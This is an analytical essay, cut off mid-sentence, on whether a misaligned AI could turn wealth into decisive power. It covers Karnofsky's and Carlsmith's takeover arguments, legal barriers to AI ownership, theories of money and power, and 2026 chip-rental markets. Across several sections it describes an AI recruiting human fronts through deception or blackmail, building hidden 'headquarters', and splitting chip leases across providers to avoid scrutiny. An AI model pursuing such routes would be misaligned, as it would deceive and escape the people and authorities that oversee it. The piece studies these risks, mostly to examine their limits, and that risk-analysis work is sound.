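# Limits on turning wealth into decisive power in an AI power grab

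## The argument that money could bring a human-level AI to power

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers worry that a capable enough one would attempt an AI power grab, an attempt to take control of human institutions against the will of the people in them. Money is one of the more ordinary means it might use. An AI that had earned or stolen a fortune could spend it on computers, property, employees and perhaps weapons, and many of those purchases would help it earn more.

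The argument requires only a human-level AI, which can do roughly what a skilled person can do at a computer. Most importantly, anyone who has the AI's files can run as many copies as the available chips allow, each able to do the work of a good engineer.

The usual standard for complete success is the "decisive strategic advantage" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This is a lead in technology and other assets large enough for an AI to dominate the world completely. Decisive power similarly means enough power to prevail over all organised opposition and keep control afterwards. How much that takes depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 but might not be today. Domination may also be much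 harder than destruction, because a ruler has to survive later attacks too. For example, someone with a stolen pathogen could kill a great many people without gaining the power to govern anyone.

A foothold is far less than decisive power. It means enough resources for an AI to keep running and growing outside human control, which might be some rented servers, a source of income and a person willing to put their name on the account. Someone could think that money would easily buy an AI a foothold but do little to bring it decisive power.

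### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could be dangerous even without the vastly superhuman abilities in research, hacking and persuasion that Bostrom and others had described. He wrote that we should worry if a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and that we should therefore worry about a similar population of AIs. He assumed that the AIs would want to do this and would coordinate with each other, and he left aside the question of why they would want to.

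His population figure comes from a short calculation. Training an AI system costs far more computing power than running it, so whoever has the hardware to train one can afterwards run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors". He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second. Then

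10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time.

The computing power used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky made these assumptions in 2022 and attached a date of around 2036 to them. He chose that date from the early end of Cotra's range and said that a later one would only make the numbers larger. He also noted that her report was a bounding exercise and did not literally predict a single system from a single training run. If either input is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the number of copies. A more important limitation for the argument about money is that the 300 million copies belong to whoever controls the training hardware. An AI that had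 escaped with only its own files could run only as many copies as it could steal, rent or buy machines for.

Karnofsky suggested that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader (someone who trades on mathematical models). The copies' income would pay for hardware to run more copies, which would earn money in turn. Some copies could also work on getting more out of each chip. He thought the population could quickly reach billions and that the AIs might end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. The cycle of earning money and buying hardware can continue only while somebody will sell the hardware at a price the copies' earnings can cover.

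Karnofsky argued that AIs would try to stop people from switching off their servers by looking for one or more "AI headquarters", meaning property they control, where they can run servers and factories safely. Human allies would obtain this property for them. The AIs might win these people over by deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later, give them valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and have them rent servers and acquire land. On paper, this early foothold would belong to humans, which could make it very hard for the authorities to notice the danger or respond to it.

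The AIs would then expand by buying more property and computing power, building factories, and arming themselves until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments today hesitate to attack many fairly small countries. If the AIs went on the offensive, they might build overwhelming quantities of military equipment, break into computer systems across the world, release biological weapons, or do some combination of these. In the meantime, a deal with a friendly government could protect them.

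The importance of money depends on the starting point. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies run hundreds of millions of AIs, which may already control drones and other weapons, so money is a supplement. In his other scenario, people have been cautious and few AIs exist, so a single AI relies mostly on money to gain power. It hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few allies and builds up its wealth from there. To an outsider, this might look like some people renting servers to run trading strategies.

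The early steps are easy to believe, since people rent servers and form companies every day. Karnofsky describes the later ones in less detail, naming kinds of weapon but saying little about who would supply the materials, in what quantity, or how long it would all take. He called the appendix that covers these steps "necessarily speculative" and meant it as a set of examples. His argument rests mostly on the size of the AI population. He holds that anything with human skills, hostile aims and numbers in the same range as humanity's is a threat to civilisation, whatever plan it chooses. That may be right, but it assumes a good deal of conversion, meaning the exchange of money for another kind of power such as military force or political authority.

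### Money among the other means of gaining power

A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had listed eleven mechanisms by which a misaligned AI might gain power, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He had in mind systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, though not necessarily at all of them. One of the mechanisms is acquiring financial resources. The AI might steal money, invest it, sell goods and services, or gain influence over people who are already rich.

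Money can at least partly buy several of the other entries: computing power, human labour (including from people willing to break the law), automated infrastructure (factories, laboratories, vehicles, power grids), the development of new technology, social influence and the capacity for destruction. It helps less with the rest: hacking, secrecy, coordination among copies of the AI, and self-improvement, although self-improvement may need a lot of hardware. Spending can even make secrecy harder because, as Carlsmith observed, manufacturing and technological development can require large and therefore noticeable infrastructure.

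He wrote that how much money an AI could get depends on its starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces. A copy running unnoticed inside a bank has very different prospects from a copy of the same program on a hijacked home computer. The competition would include humans and other AIs, some of them working for the defence. He similarly said of the list as a whole that going from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. These estimates cover every mechanism together and don't isolate the contribution of money.

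*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates an AI gaining power from humanity losing it. Money counts as power in the broad sense that Bales and Carlsmith use, because it helps with almost any goal, so an AI with a billion dollars has gained power. But nobody else has necessarily lost control of anything; there are thousands of human billionaires, and none of them rules the world. Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment. The closest to a successful power grab is what he calls disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He concludes that the most radical kinds would require AI to be extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

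### The financial route in three premises

The financial route is the path on which an AI first gathers money and then buys what it needs to gain power. Taken out of Karnofsky's story and put as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The AI can gather great wealth.
2. Wealth can buy the inputs that a power grab needs.
3. Those inputs suffice for decisive power.

The first premise is open to doubt, because markets are competitive, banks look for thieves, and other people will have capable AIs too. It is still worth granting for the sake of argument, since a human-level AI that can be copied could plausibly earn a lot. And if even a very rich AI could not use its money to take power, there is no need to settle how rich it would become.

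Limits on what money can do affect the other two premises. The second fails if the people who hold some necessary input refuse to sell it, or if not enough of it is available in time. The third can fail even if every purchase goes through. An AI might own the servers, employ the staff and pay the soldiers, but the soldiers might still desert when fighting starts. In either case, more money would stop adding power beyond some point.

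The two premises are also much easier to satisfy for a foothold than for decisive power. A foothold requires things that strangers sell to each other online every day, while decisive power requires whatever it takes to beat armies and governments that know they are under attack. Someone can therefore accept that money could get an AI a headquarters without accepting that it could get the AI decisive power. A misaligned AI could still be dangerous if the second or third premise failed, because hacking, threats and persuasion don't have to involve money.

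### A buyer without legal standing

The second premise faces a difficulty because an AI has no legal personality, so it cannot buy anything in its own name. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?* (2025) explains that legal personality allows an entity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. According to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), the vast majority of legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person, human beings and juridical persons such as companies. An AI is neither, and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, also says in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI has no legal personality, so the legal issues fall on the people and companies that use it.

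Some American states have passed laws to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho was the first. Its statute, which began as a 2022 bill, denies personhood to AI, animals and "environmental elements", according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four states with such prohibitions. An Ohio bill would also stop AIs from owning property or serving as company managers, Kaste reported in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (2026).

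None of this stops an AI from running a business day to day. At a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, according to Quinn in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). But Luna cannot be a party to a contract, so the lease and the employment agreements need the name of a person or a company. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that people could use an AI agent to raise money or buy companies, but that an agent probably could not form a limited liability company because the state's rules have "human touches" built in, Government Technology reported. Taking over a company that a human has already formed may be easier. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), by Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, cites Nay's earlier argument that the law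 of several states does not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Even then, the AI would only direct the company, which would own the assets.

An AI must therefore make every purchase through an account that someone else opened or through a front, which is a person or company that holds property or signs contracts for a hidden principal. This is hardly an obstacle for small purchases. Karnofsky pointed out that nobody has to turn up in person to rent server time, so an AI could impersonate a customer. It could also sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, if the other party was willing to deal.

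The AI would have trouble keeping what it has bought. If a human front keeps the money, the AI cannot go to court. If the police become suspicious, they can question the front and perhaps frighten them. And a front who was happy to rent a few servers may hesitate to arrange a data centre, which needs land, permits and a large electricity supply, and involves many more people who will want to know who the customer is.

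The law could change. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum told Kaste that recognising AIs as legal persons for limited purposes "could happen tomorrow if someone wanted it to". Delaware has come closest to trying something like it. Under the proposal that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe, an AI agent would manage a new type of company that could hold property and take on obligations in its own name. The test would be supervised, last 30 months and exclude banking. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires an existing Delaware entity to be the company's sole member and to swear that it can terminate the agent. As of 19 November 2026, Quinn reported, no one had introduced the bill. If it passed as written, a misaligned AI would have a lawful company to work through, but a supervisor could switch the AI off and officials could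 audit the records.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) would go further and give AIs themselves the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for injury. They expect this to make catastrophe less likely, since without such rights humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering the other. Hoel and Aguirre expect the opposite, arguing that companies run only by machines would lead to human disempowerment. Either way, an AI with those rights could keep a fortune without trusting a front to hold it, and could sue anyone who stole from it.

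## What it means for money to reach a ceiling

Even if an AI could keep its fortune safe, through a reliable front or a change in the law, it would still need to find people willing to sell it what it needs. A ceiling is a level of power that more money cannot raise, either at all or in the time available. An absolute ceiling is different from milder obstacles such as a high price, though people often say that money can't buy something when they only mean that it is expensive.

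A high price is the simplest obstacle, and enough money removes it. Most people can't afford a house on the seafront, but someone rich enough can. High prices alone would therefore do little to stop an AI that has already become very rich.

Diminishing returns mean that each extra dollar buys less than the one before. The tenth hour of piano lessons in a week teaches a beginner much less than the first, but it still teaches something. Whether these small gains eventually add up to a lot depends on how quickly they shrink.

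A delay is different again. Even a millionaire with an excellent surgeon has to wait weeks for a broken leg to heal. Delays matter to a power grab when there is a deadline. If the authorities are going to find the AI within a year, a factory that takes three years to build is useless to it. The same delay would matter little to an AI that could stay hidden for a decade.

A ceiling is absolute if no sum is enough, however long the buyer waits. For example, nobody can buy a twenty-fifth hour in the day. But a busy person can free up an hour by paying someone else to do the shopping. So an AI's inability to buy something would keep it from decisive power only if it needed that thing and had no substitute.

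### Baldwin's comparison of money and power

The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Money and Power* (1971) that money is a thing someone has, while power is a relation between people, in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He therefore thought it was confused to compare power with money, as the social scientists Talcott Parsons and Karl Deutsch had done in the 1960s, when Deutsch described power as the currency of politics. Baldwin thought it more useful to compare political power with purchasing power, which requires a seller as well as a buyer because A has to get B to sell something.

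Purchasing power varies in weight (how much a buyer can spend), scope (which things the money will buy) and domain (which people will accept it). Most of us overlook scope and domain because money buys almost anything from almost anyone in daily life. Baldwin listed atomic bombs, nerve gas and certain kinds of friendship as things outside money's scope. For domain, he pointed out that an American quarter won't work in a French vending machine. An AI that doubled its fortune would double the weight of its purchasing power, but the same people might still refuse to sell it the same things.

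In a later article, *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin discussed the fungibility of power, which is how far a resource useful in one domain works in another. The owner of an oil field can easily turn it into a factory by selling one and buying the other, but a country can't so easily turn a nuclear deterrent into leadership of the Third World. Political resources lack the common measure and means of exchange that economic resources have, so political exchange is more like barter. The nearest political counterpart to money that Baldwin could find was the symbols of legitimate authority, such as a title or a police uniform, which usually work only within narrow limits. He suspected that these limits help keep government constitutional.

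He expected money to rank fairly high among political resources, along with time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises. So money is useful in politics, but less reliably than in a shop.

Baldwin also offered an explanation for why apparently powerful countries so often fail to get their way. He thought observers, who tend to blame weak leadership or a lack of will, had usually misjudged the country's resources, because it had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". A resource can even do harm in the wrong setting. Threatening the voters of New Haven with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in an election for mayor. Money can also be a liability, for example when a candidate is caught buying votes.

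Baldwin therefore proposed that analysts start by assuming that power resources work only in particular situations, and revise that assumption when they find evidence against it. On that approach, someone who says that a rich AI could take over should say who would sell it what, and what each purchase would let it do. This is a fair demand, but Baldwin's assumption is a starting point for research and doesn't show that any particular purchase would fail.

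### Mann and Walzer on what money can become

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1986) distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from organisations that give people meaning, norms and rituals, such as churches. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume natural materials. In his preface to the 2012 edition, Mann defines military power as the organisation of concentrated lethal violence. Political power is the central regulation of a territory, and only states have it. Unlike many sociologists, Mann separates military power from state power, because many armed forces, from feudal levies to guerrillas, have not belonged to a state.

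In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, G. William Domhoff takes Mann's theory to imply that any of these kinds of power can turn into any other, much as energy changes form. History offers some support, since money has bought military power on a large scale before. Late medieval merchants lent their rulers money for larger armies because they wanted protection from bandits and petty lords and hoped to gain new markets. The British East India Company, a trading business, had an army that Mann counts among those substantially independent of states.

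Wealth has turned into other kinds of power through organisations. In his *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann, Ralph Schroeder interprets Mann as saying that power always has to be based in an organisation. To get military power, a buyer must therefore build an army or take one over, and the people in it may have aims of their own. Merchants who lent to their rulers got protection in return, but the rulers controlled the armies. Mann also thinks that states, once they exist, have powers of their own that can't be explained entirely by the wealth, force and belief that created them. Converting wealth into other kinds of power has also been easier in some places than others. According to Domhoff, the state always controlled economic networks in China, whereas in the United States economic networks dominate the ideological, military and political ones.

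The philosopher Michael Walzer focused on what money should be allowed to buy. His chapter *Money and commodities*, in *Spheres of Justice*, begins with what he calls the naive view, that money is all-important and can get past every moral barrier. He countered it with a list of "blocked exchanges", things a society forbids anyone to sell. According to a reader's summary, *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), they include human beings, votes, the decisions of officials, criminal justice and exemption from military service. Jeremy Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, replied that it is a mistake to sort goods mainly by whether they exchange for money, and that we should be willing to question what a good means to people. His objection concerns why some sales are wrong, while an AI planning a power grab would care more about whether they could happen.

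Baldwin, Mann and Walzer would disagree about how freely money converts into power. Baldwin would presume that it doesn't until someone shows that it does. Mann's history suggests that conversion is common, at least where someone can build the right organisation and has the time. Walzer's list implies that money would convert too easily if nobody stopped it, since there would be little point in banning bribery if officials never took bribes. A ban is therefore some evidence that the forbidden purchase would work. A misaligned AI that didn't share the moral reasons for the ban would need to worry only about enforcement.

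Enforcement changes with politics. Michael Ignatieff writes in *The Price of Everything* that people bought public offices and seats in legislatures in Adam Smith's day, and that rich men were still buying their way out of conscription during the American Civil War. Ending these practices took long political struggles, and later struggles could presumably bring some of them back.

Baldwin's caution seems the best guide for an AI trying to gain power quickly, since he wrote about particular attempts to influence particular people, while the conversions Mann describes often took generations. Still, a human-level AI running in thousands of copies might build organisations much faster than medieval merchants did.

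### Four reasons why conversion fails

At least four things could stop a buyer with plenty of money from getting what they want. Separating them is useful because the buyer would try to get around each one differently.

One is rationing, in which the seller allocates the supply by contract, queue or personal choice instead of selling to the highest bidder. If someone has rented a flat until next June, another person can't get it from the landlord by offering more. Sellers of advanced chips may likewise have promised their output to other customers. But buyers can often get around rationing. The would-be tenant could pay the current one to move out, take over the lease or wait until June. Rationing amounts to a ceiling only if the people who already hold the supply also refuse to pass it on and new supply arrives too late.

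Sometimes the law forbids the sale of a good that may still work for someone who buys it anyway. A kidney bought illegally still filters blood. States keep some weapons for themselves in this way. A ban reduces the number of sellers and leads those who remain to charge more for the risk of prison, so for small quantities it may only raise the price. It comes closer to a ceiling when few people have the good, the authorities watch all of them, and the buyer needs a lot of it. The buyer might also look for a country with laxer laws, in which case the ban is only as effective as the laws of the most lenient country.

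In other cases the seller is willing, but no contract can guarantee that the buyer gets what they paid for. Someone paid to keep a secret can still reveal it, and a court is unlikely to help. Loyalty in a crisis is similar, since a soldier can accept wages for years before anyone learns whether he will fight. Offering more money may not help much, because it may attract the people who care most about money and would leave for a better offer.

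A buyer can partly remedy this too, by delaying payment until the job is finished or by building a relationship in which both sides expect to benefit for years. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, criticising Michael Sandel's book *What Money Can't Buy*, argued that love isn't for sale in a single transaction, but that people can exchange some such things through long-term barter. An AI might do the same by being useful to its allies for a long time. But such relationships take time to form, and an ally has less reason to stay loyal once the AI looks likely to lose.

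Finally, buying on a large scale can make further buying harder. A developer who quietly buys one house on a street pays the ordinary price. If the neighbours realise that the developer needs the whole street, the last few can demand far more, and some may organise to block the project. This obstacle is easy to miss because the first purchases succeed. A small purchase might show that a good is for sale, but not that a buyer could get a thousand times as much.

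Several of these problems can arise at once. An AI trying to buy an official's cooperation would be making an illegal deal that it couldn't enforce, and each additional official it approached might report it.

### How one missing input can cap the rest

Suppose that an AI can buy as much as it likes of one input but can't buy another at all. Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine, called the constant elasticity of substitution function:

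P = (0.5x^r + 0.5y^r)^(1/r)

Here P is the power the AI ends up with, x is the input it can buy, such as equipment, and y is the input it can't buy, such as officers who will obey it. The number r describes how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as r falls they become harder to swap. If r is negative, the AI has no power unless it has some of both.

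Fix y at 1, so that the AI has a little of what it can't buy and cannot get any more. With r = −1, the formula simplifies to

P = 2x ÷ (x + 1).

Raising x from 1 to 100 then lifts P only from 1 to 1.98, and P never reaches 2 however much the AI spends. With r = 0.5, the same purchase gives

P = (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)^2 = 30.25.

The table adds a case in between, where r is only slightly negative.

| Amount bought (x) | P when r = −1 | P when r = −0.1 | P when r = 0.5 |
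|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.69 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 17.6 | 266 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 1,024 | none |

All three columns show diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in x multiplies P by less than ten. Only the column for r = −1 shows a ceiling that would matter in practice. At r = −0.1 the ceiling is so high that an AI with a thousand units is still far below it. So even when an essential input can't be bought, the buyer can still gain a lot of power.

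Suppose decisive power requires P = 10, a figure chosen only for the example. With r = 0.5, the AI would need to buy about 28 units of x, and with r = −0.1, about 200. With r = −1, no amount would be enough. An AI in that position would do much better to seek more y by means other than money, such as persuasion. If it had 100 units of x, doubling y from 1 to 2 would raise its power from 1.98 to 3.92.

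This is only an illustration. Nobody knows the value of r for a power grab, and a real attempt would involve many inputs, some much easier to replace than others. The value could also change, for instance if machines became able to do work that now requires loyal people. But whether money reaches a ceiling depends on how easily inputs can replace one another, and people can assume an answer to that without noticing.

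Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, made such an assumption when he scored the power of forty countries. He added up points for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, and multiplied the total by a factor for strategy and will. The Soviet Union came out at 67.5 and the United States at 35. Baldwin complained that the method mostly ignored who was trying to get whom to do what. Adding the points also implies that extra economic strength can fully make up for missing military strength, which is what is in dispute for the financial route. Baldwin's complaint also applies to the formula for P, which treats power as a single quantity that is the same in every situation.

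### Why more options need not help

Money gives an AI more options. Formally, if an agent can choose freely from a set of options, adding to the set cannot lower the best outcome it can attain, because it can ignore the additions. But the additions need not raise that outcome either. For example, if the only bridge to an island has washed away, a traveller trying to get there gains nothing when the local garage starts selling ten more kinds of car.

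In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply similar caution to the resources of AI systems, which include money, computation, infrastructure and help from people. They write that additional resources don't necessarily increase harmful influence, since they may be irrelevant to the task, unreliable or effectively restricted. Some may even help people monitor the system. They represent an AI's effective power as a function of its cognitive capabilities, its autonomy, its access to resources, the authority people have delegated to it, its coordination with other systems, and the surrounding institutions and controls. They deliberately leave the form of the function open, so it doesn't establish whether a great deal of money could make up for a lack of authority.

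The formal result also assumes that old options stay available when new ones appear. This is reasonable for a shopper choosing between cars but less so for an AI in hiding. Once others know it is rich, sellers may raise their prices and investigators may start asking where the money came from, so the AI could lose options it had when it was poor.

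## Advanced chips and who can get them

A misaligned AI would probably spend heavily on computing power first, since every extra copy of it would need chips. Public figures on computing power are also unusually good, which makes it a useful place to look for a limit on what the AI's money could buy.

The chips that matter are the ones in AI data centres. Most are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, though Google and Amazon design their own. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, adds up different models by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which buyers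 also care about.

### Why supply is slow to follow price

Makers of advanced chips can't quickly increase production when prices rise. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading AI processors sold outside China, including Nvidia's. TSMC needs machines that print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, and even in a factory that is already running, a batch of chips takes a few months to make.

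The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed them data very quickly. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC or another specialist then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any stage holds back the rest, because even a large stock of processors is worth little without memory. In the formula for combining inputs, r would be well below zero here.

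Finished chips still need a building with power and cooling. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Constructing the building and connecting it to the grid usually takes far longer. Cloud companies and AI developers also order chips and memory well in advance, so much of the output is sold before it is made. Paying more today therefore affects who gets the existing chips more than it affects how many new ones are made.

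The supply of advanced chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier. In October 2026, it estimated from data through mid-2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to a report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

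An AI that could wait a year would therefore find a much larger market, though its competitors would have grown too. Spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, but Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep rising so fast.

### How sellers ration

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Several of these companies rent their chips out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and run on rented capacity. The five best-resourced AI developers probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so a rich newcomer could in principle get capacity by outbidding many smaller users.

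In practice, most of those users have contracts. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), companies committed almost all new capacity in 2026 to contracts of up to five years, and the market for leases of under three years nearly stopped. The large AI developers and cloud companies got the capacity partly because they could raise money more easily. Data centre owners often borrow to build, and lenders much prefer five years of payments from Google to five years of payments from an unknown company.

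A rich AI could address the lender's worry by having a front company pay for a full five-year lease in advance, which would leave the landlord little reason to fear a default. But the landlord might wonder where an unknown company got several billion dollars, and would probably want to know what it planned to run. A known customer can answer both questions easily, so it has an advantage even at the same price.

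Governments also sometimes decide who gets chips first. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. It instead considers each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions (BIS 2026). Exporters have to certify that the United States has enough supply and that the sale won't delay American orders, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A Chinese buyer therefore can't get ahead of an American one just by offering more money.

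A buyer can get around the queue for chips by renting them from a company that has rented more than it needs. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some start-ups were quietly trying to sublet in this way. A front company for an AI could also buy a small cloud company and take over its chips, contracts and reputation. That would probably be easier than persuading Nvidia to treat a new customer as an important one.

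### Rental prices in 2026

Renting chips matters more than buying them for an AI that wants to move fast, because rented chips are already installed. Rental prices rose for most of 2026. Epoch AI reported that by May the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and it thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

Even older chips became more expensive to rent. On 7 September, renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, 22% more than a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Chips normally lose value as they age, and the H100 was four years old, but companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had apparently settled for it.

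These prices are less precise than they look. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median price in 36 advertisements from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was almost 30% higher, so the estimated cost of computing power depends on which measure is used.

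Prices for the newer chips then started to fall. Parekh relayed figures from Ornn showing that the price of the B300, one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, fell 24% between mid-October and late November. The H200 had fallen 16% and the B200 about 9% from their recent peaks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus and reported that multi-year rates for some of the most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news report. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell only 10% in November. The 30 to 40% figure covers only some chips, which may explain part of the difference.

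财联社 attributes the fall to a new American export rule, expensive financing and delays in building data centres, which had left AI companies with less use for chips. SemiAnalysis puts more weight on new supply and denies that demand had weakened. Under either explanation, chips would be easier to get for a buyer with plenty of cash.

The fall also followed a very large rise. This table compares Ornn's early September prices with the late November prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two sets may come from different indexes, so small differences mean little.

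| Price per hour | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | not given |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

The B200 still cost about 40% more than in early September after the surplus appeared. The H200 is another reason to be cautious about H100-equivalents. It does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, and in late November it cost more than twice as much.

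### Whether small lots are easier to get

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips on a huge scale, said on 28 November that lots of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly linked clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). If he is right, computing power is becoming easier to buy for an AI that only needs scattered machines, but harder for one that needs a single enormous cluster.

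Musk has an interest in saying that his most expensive product is in demand, but his claim has some support. Gavin Baker, an early Nvidia investor who may also gain from high chip prices, said in December that companies wanting at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough capacity even when they offered more than November's prices, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). SpaceX was itself looking for outside GB300s to run its AI model Grok, and Musk said he would consider only chips that were already switched on.

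In a well-documented price cut, SpaceX lowered its rate for Blackwell chips in small clusters from $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh notes that large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much. The cut therefore removed the extra amount small customers had been paying, without giving them a discount compared with the largest ones.

Some large blocks were on the market too. A buyer in early December could reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, 华尔街见闻 reported. SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s, which it expected Anthropic to give up, for early 2027 at around $5 an hour. A year of that cluster would cost

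50,000 × $5 × 8,760 hours = $2.19 billion.

These reports are compatible if the shortage was mainly of large clusters of the newest chips, available immediately. Customers willing to take older chips, or to wait two or three months, had a better chance of getting chips.

### What a billion dollars rents

If an AI spent $1 billion renting H100 chips for a year at $2.88 an hour each, which is within the range of 2026 prices, it would get about 39,600 of them. Each chip would cost $2.88 × 8,760 hours = $25,229. The total is roughly 0.2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025.

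At the late November price of $2.95, the number falls slightly, to 38,700. The share falls much more, because the stock has grown. The stock would reach 60 million by the end of 2026 if it tripled again that year, as Epoch AI expected in May, or about 53 million if new sales grew two and a half times instead. Either way, a billion dollars now rents around 0.07% of the total. An AI with a fixed fortune would therefore get a smaller share of the world's computing power every year, even if its money bought more.

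The number of chips that $1 billion can rent also depends on which price is right. It rents 32,300 H100s at October's median advertised price and 41,700 at the price in actual deals. The same amount would rent only about 10,500 B300s.

These figures can't just be multiplied by a hundred for a larger fortune. At $2.95 an hour, $100 billion would rent nearly 4 million H100s, but nobody has that many idle, and trying to get them would push up the price. The estimate is more reasonable for $1 billion. The AI would need at least eight leases to keep each one under 5,000 chips, and it could spread them over several providers and fronts.

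### Running copies and training a rival

38,700 chips is a lot for running copies of an existing AI and very little for training a new one that could compete with the best. Karnofsky's figures of 10^14 operations per second for each copy and 10^30 operations for training make the difference easy to see. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so it could run ten copies at full speed. The whole billion dollars' worth could run

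38,700 × 10 = 387,000 copies.

Real systems get only part of a chip's peak speed. At a third of peak speed, the AI would have about 130,000 copies, each costing around 90 cents an hour. If Karnofsky's figure for one copy is ten times too low, the cost rises to about $9 an hour, which is still much less than a skilled engineer earns. The price of computing power alone would do little to stop the AI from growing, provided its copies could find paid work.

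Repeating the training run would be another matter. With every chip working at its peak, it would take

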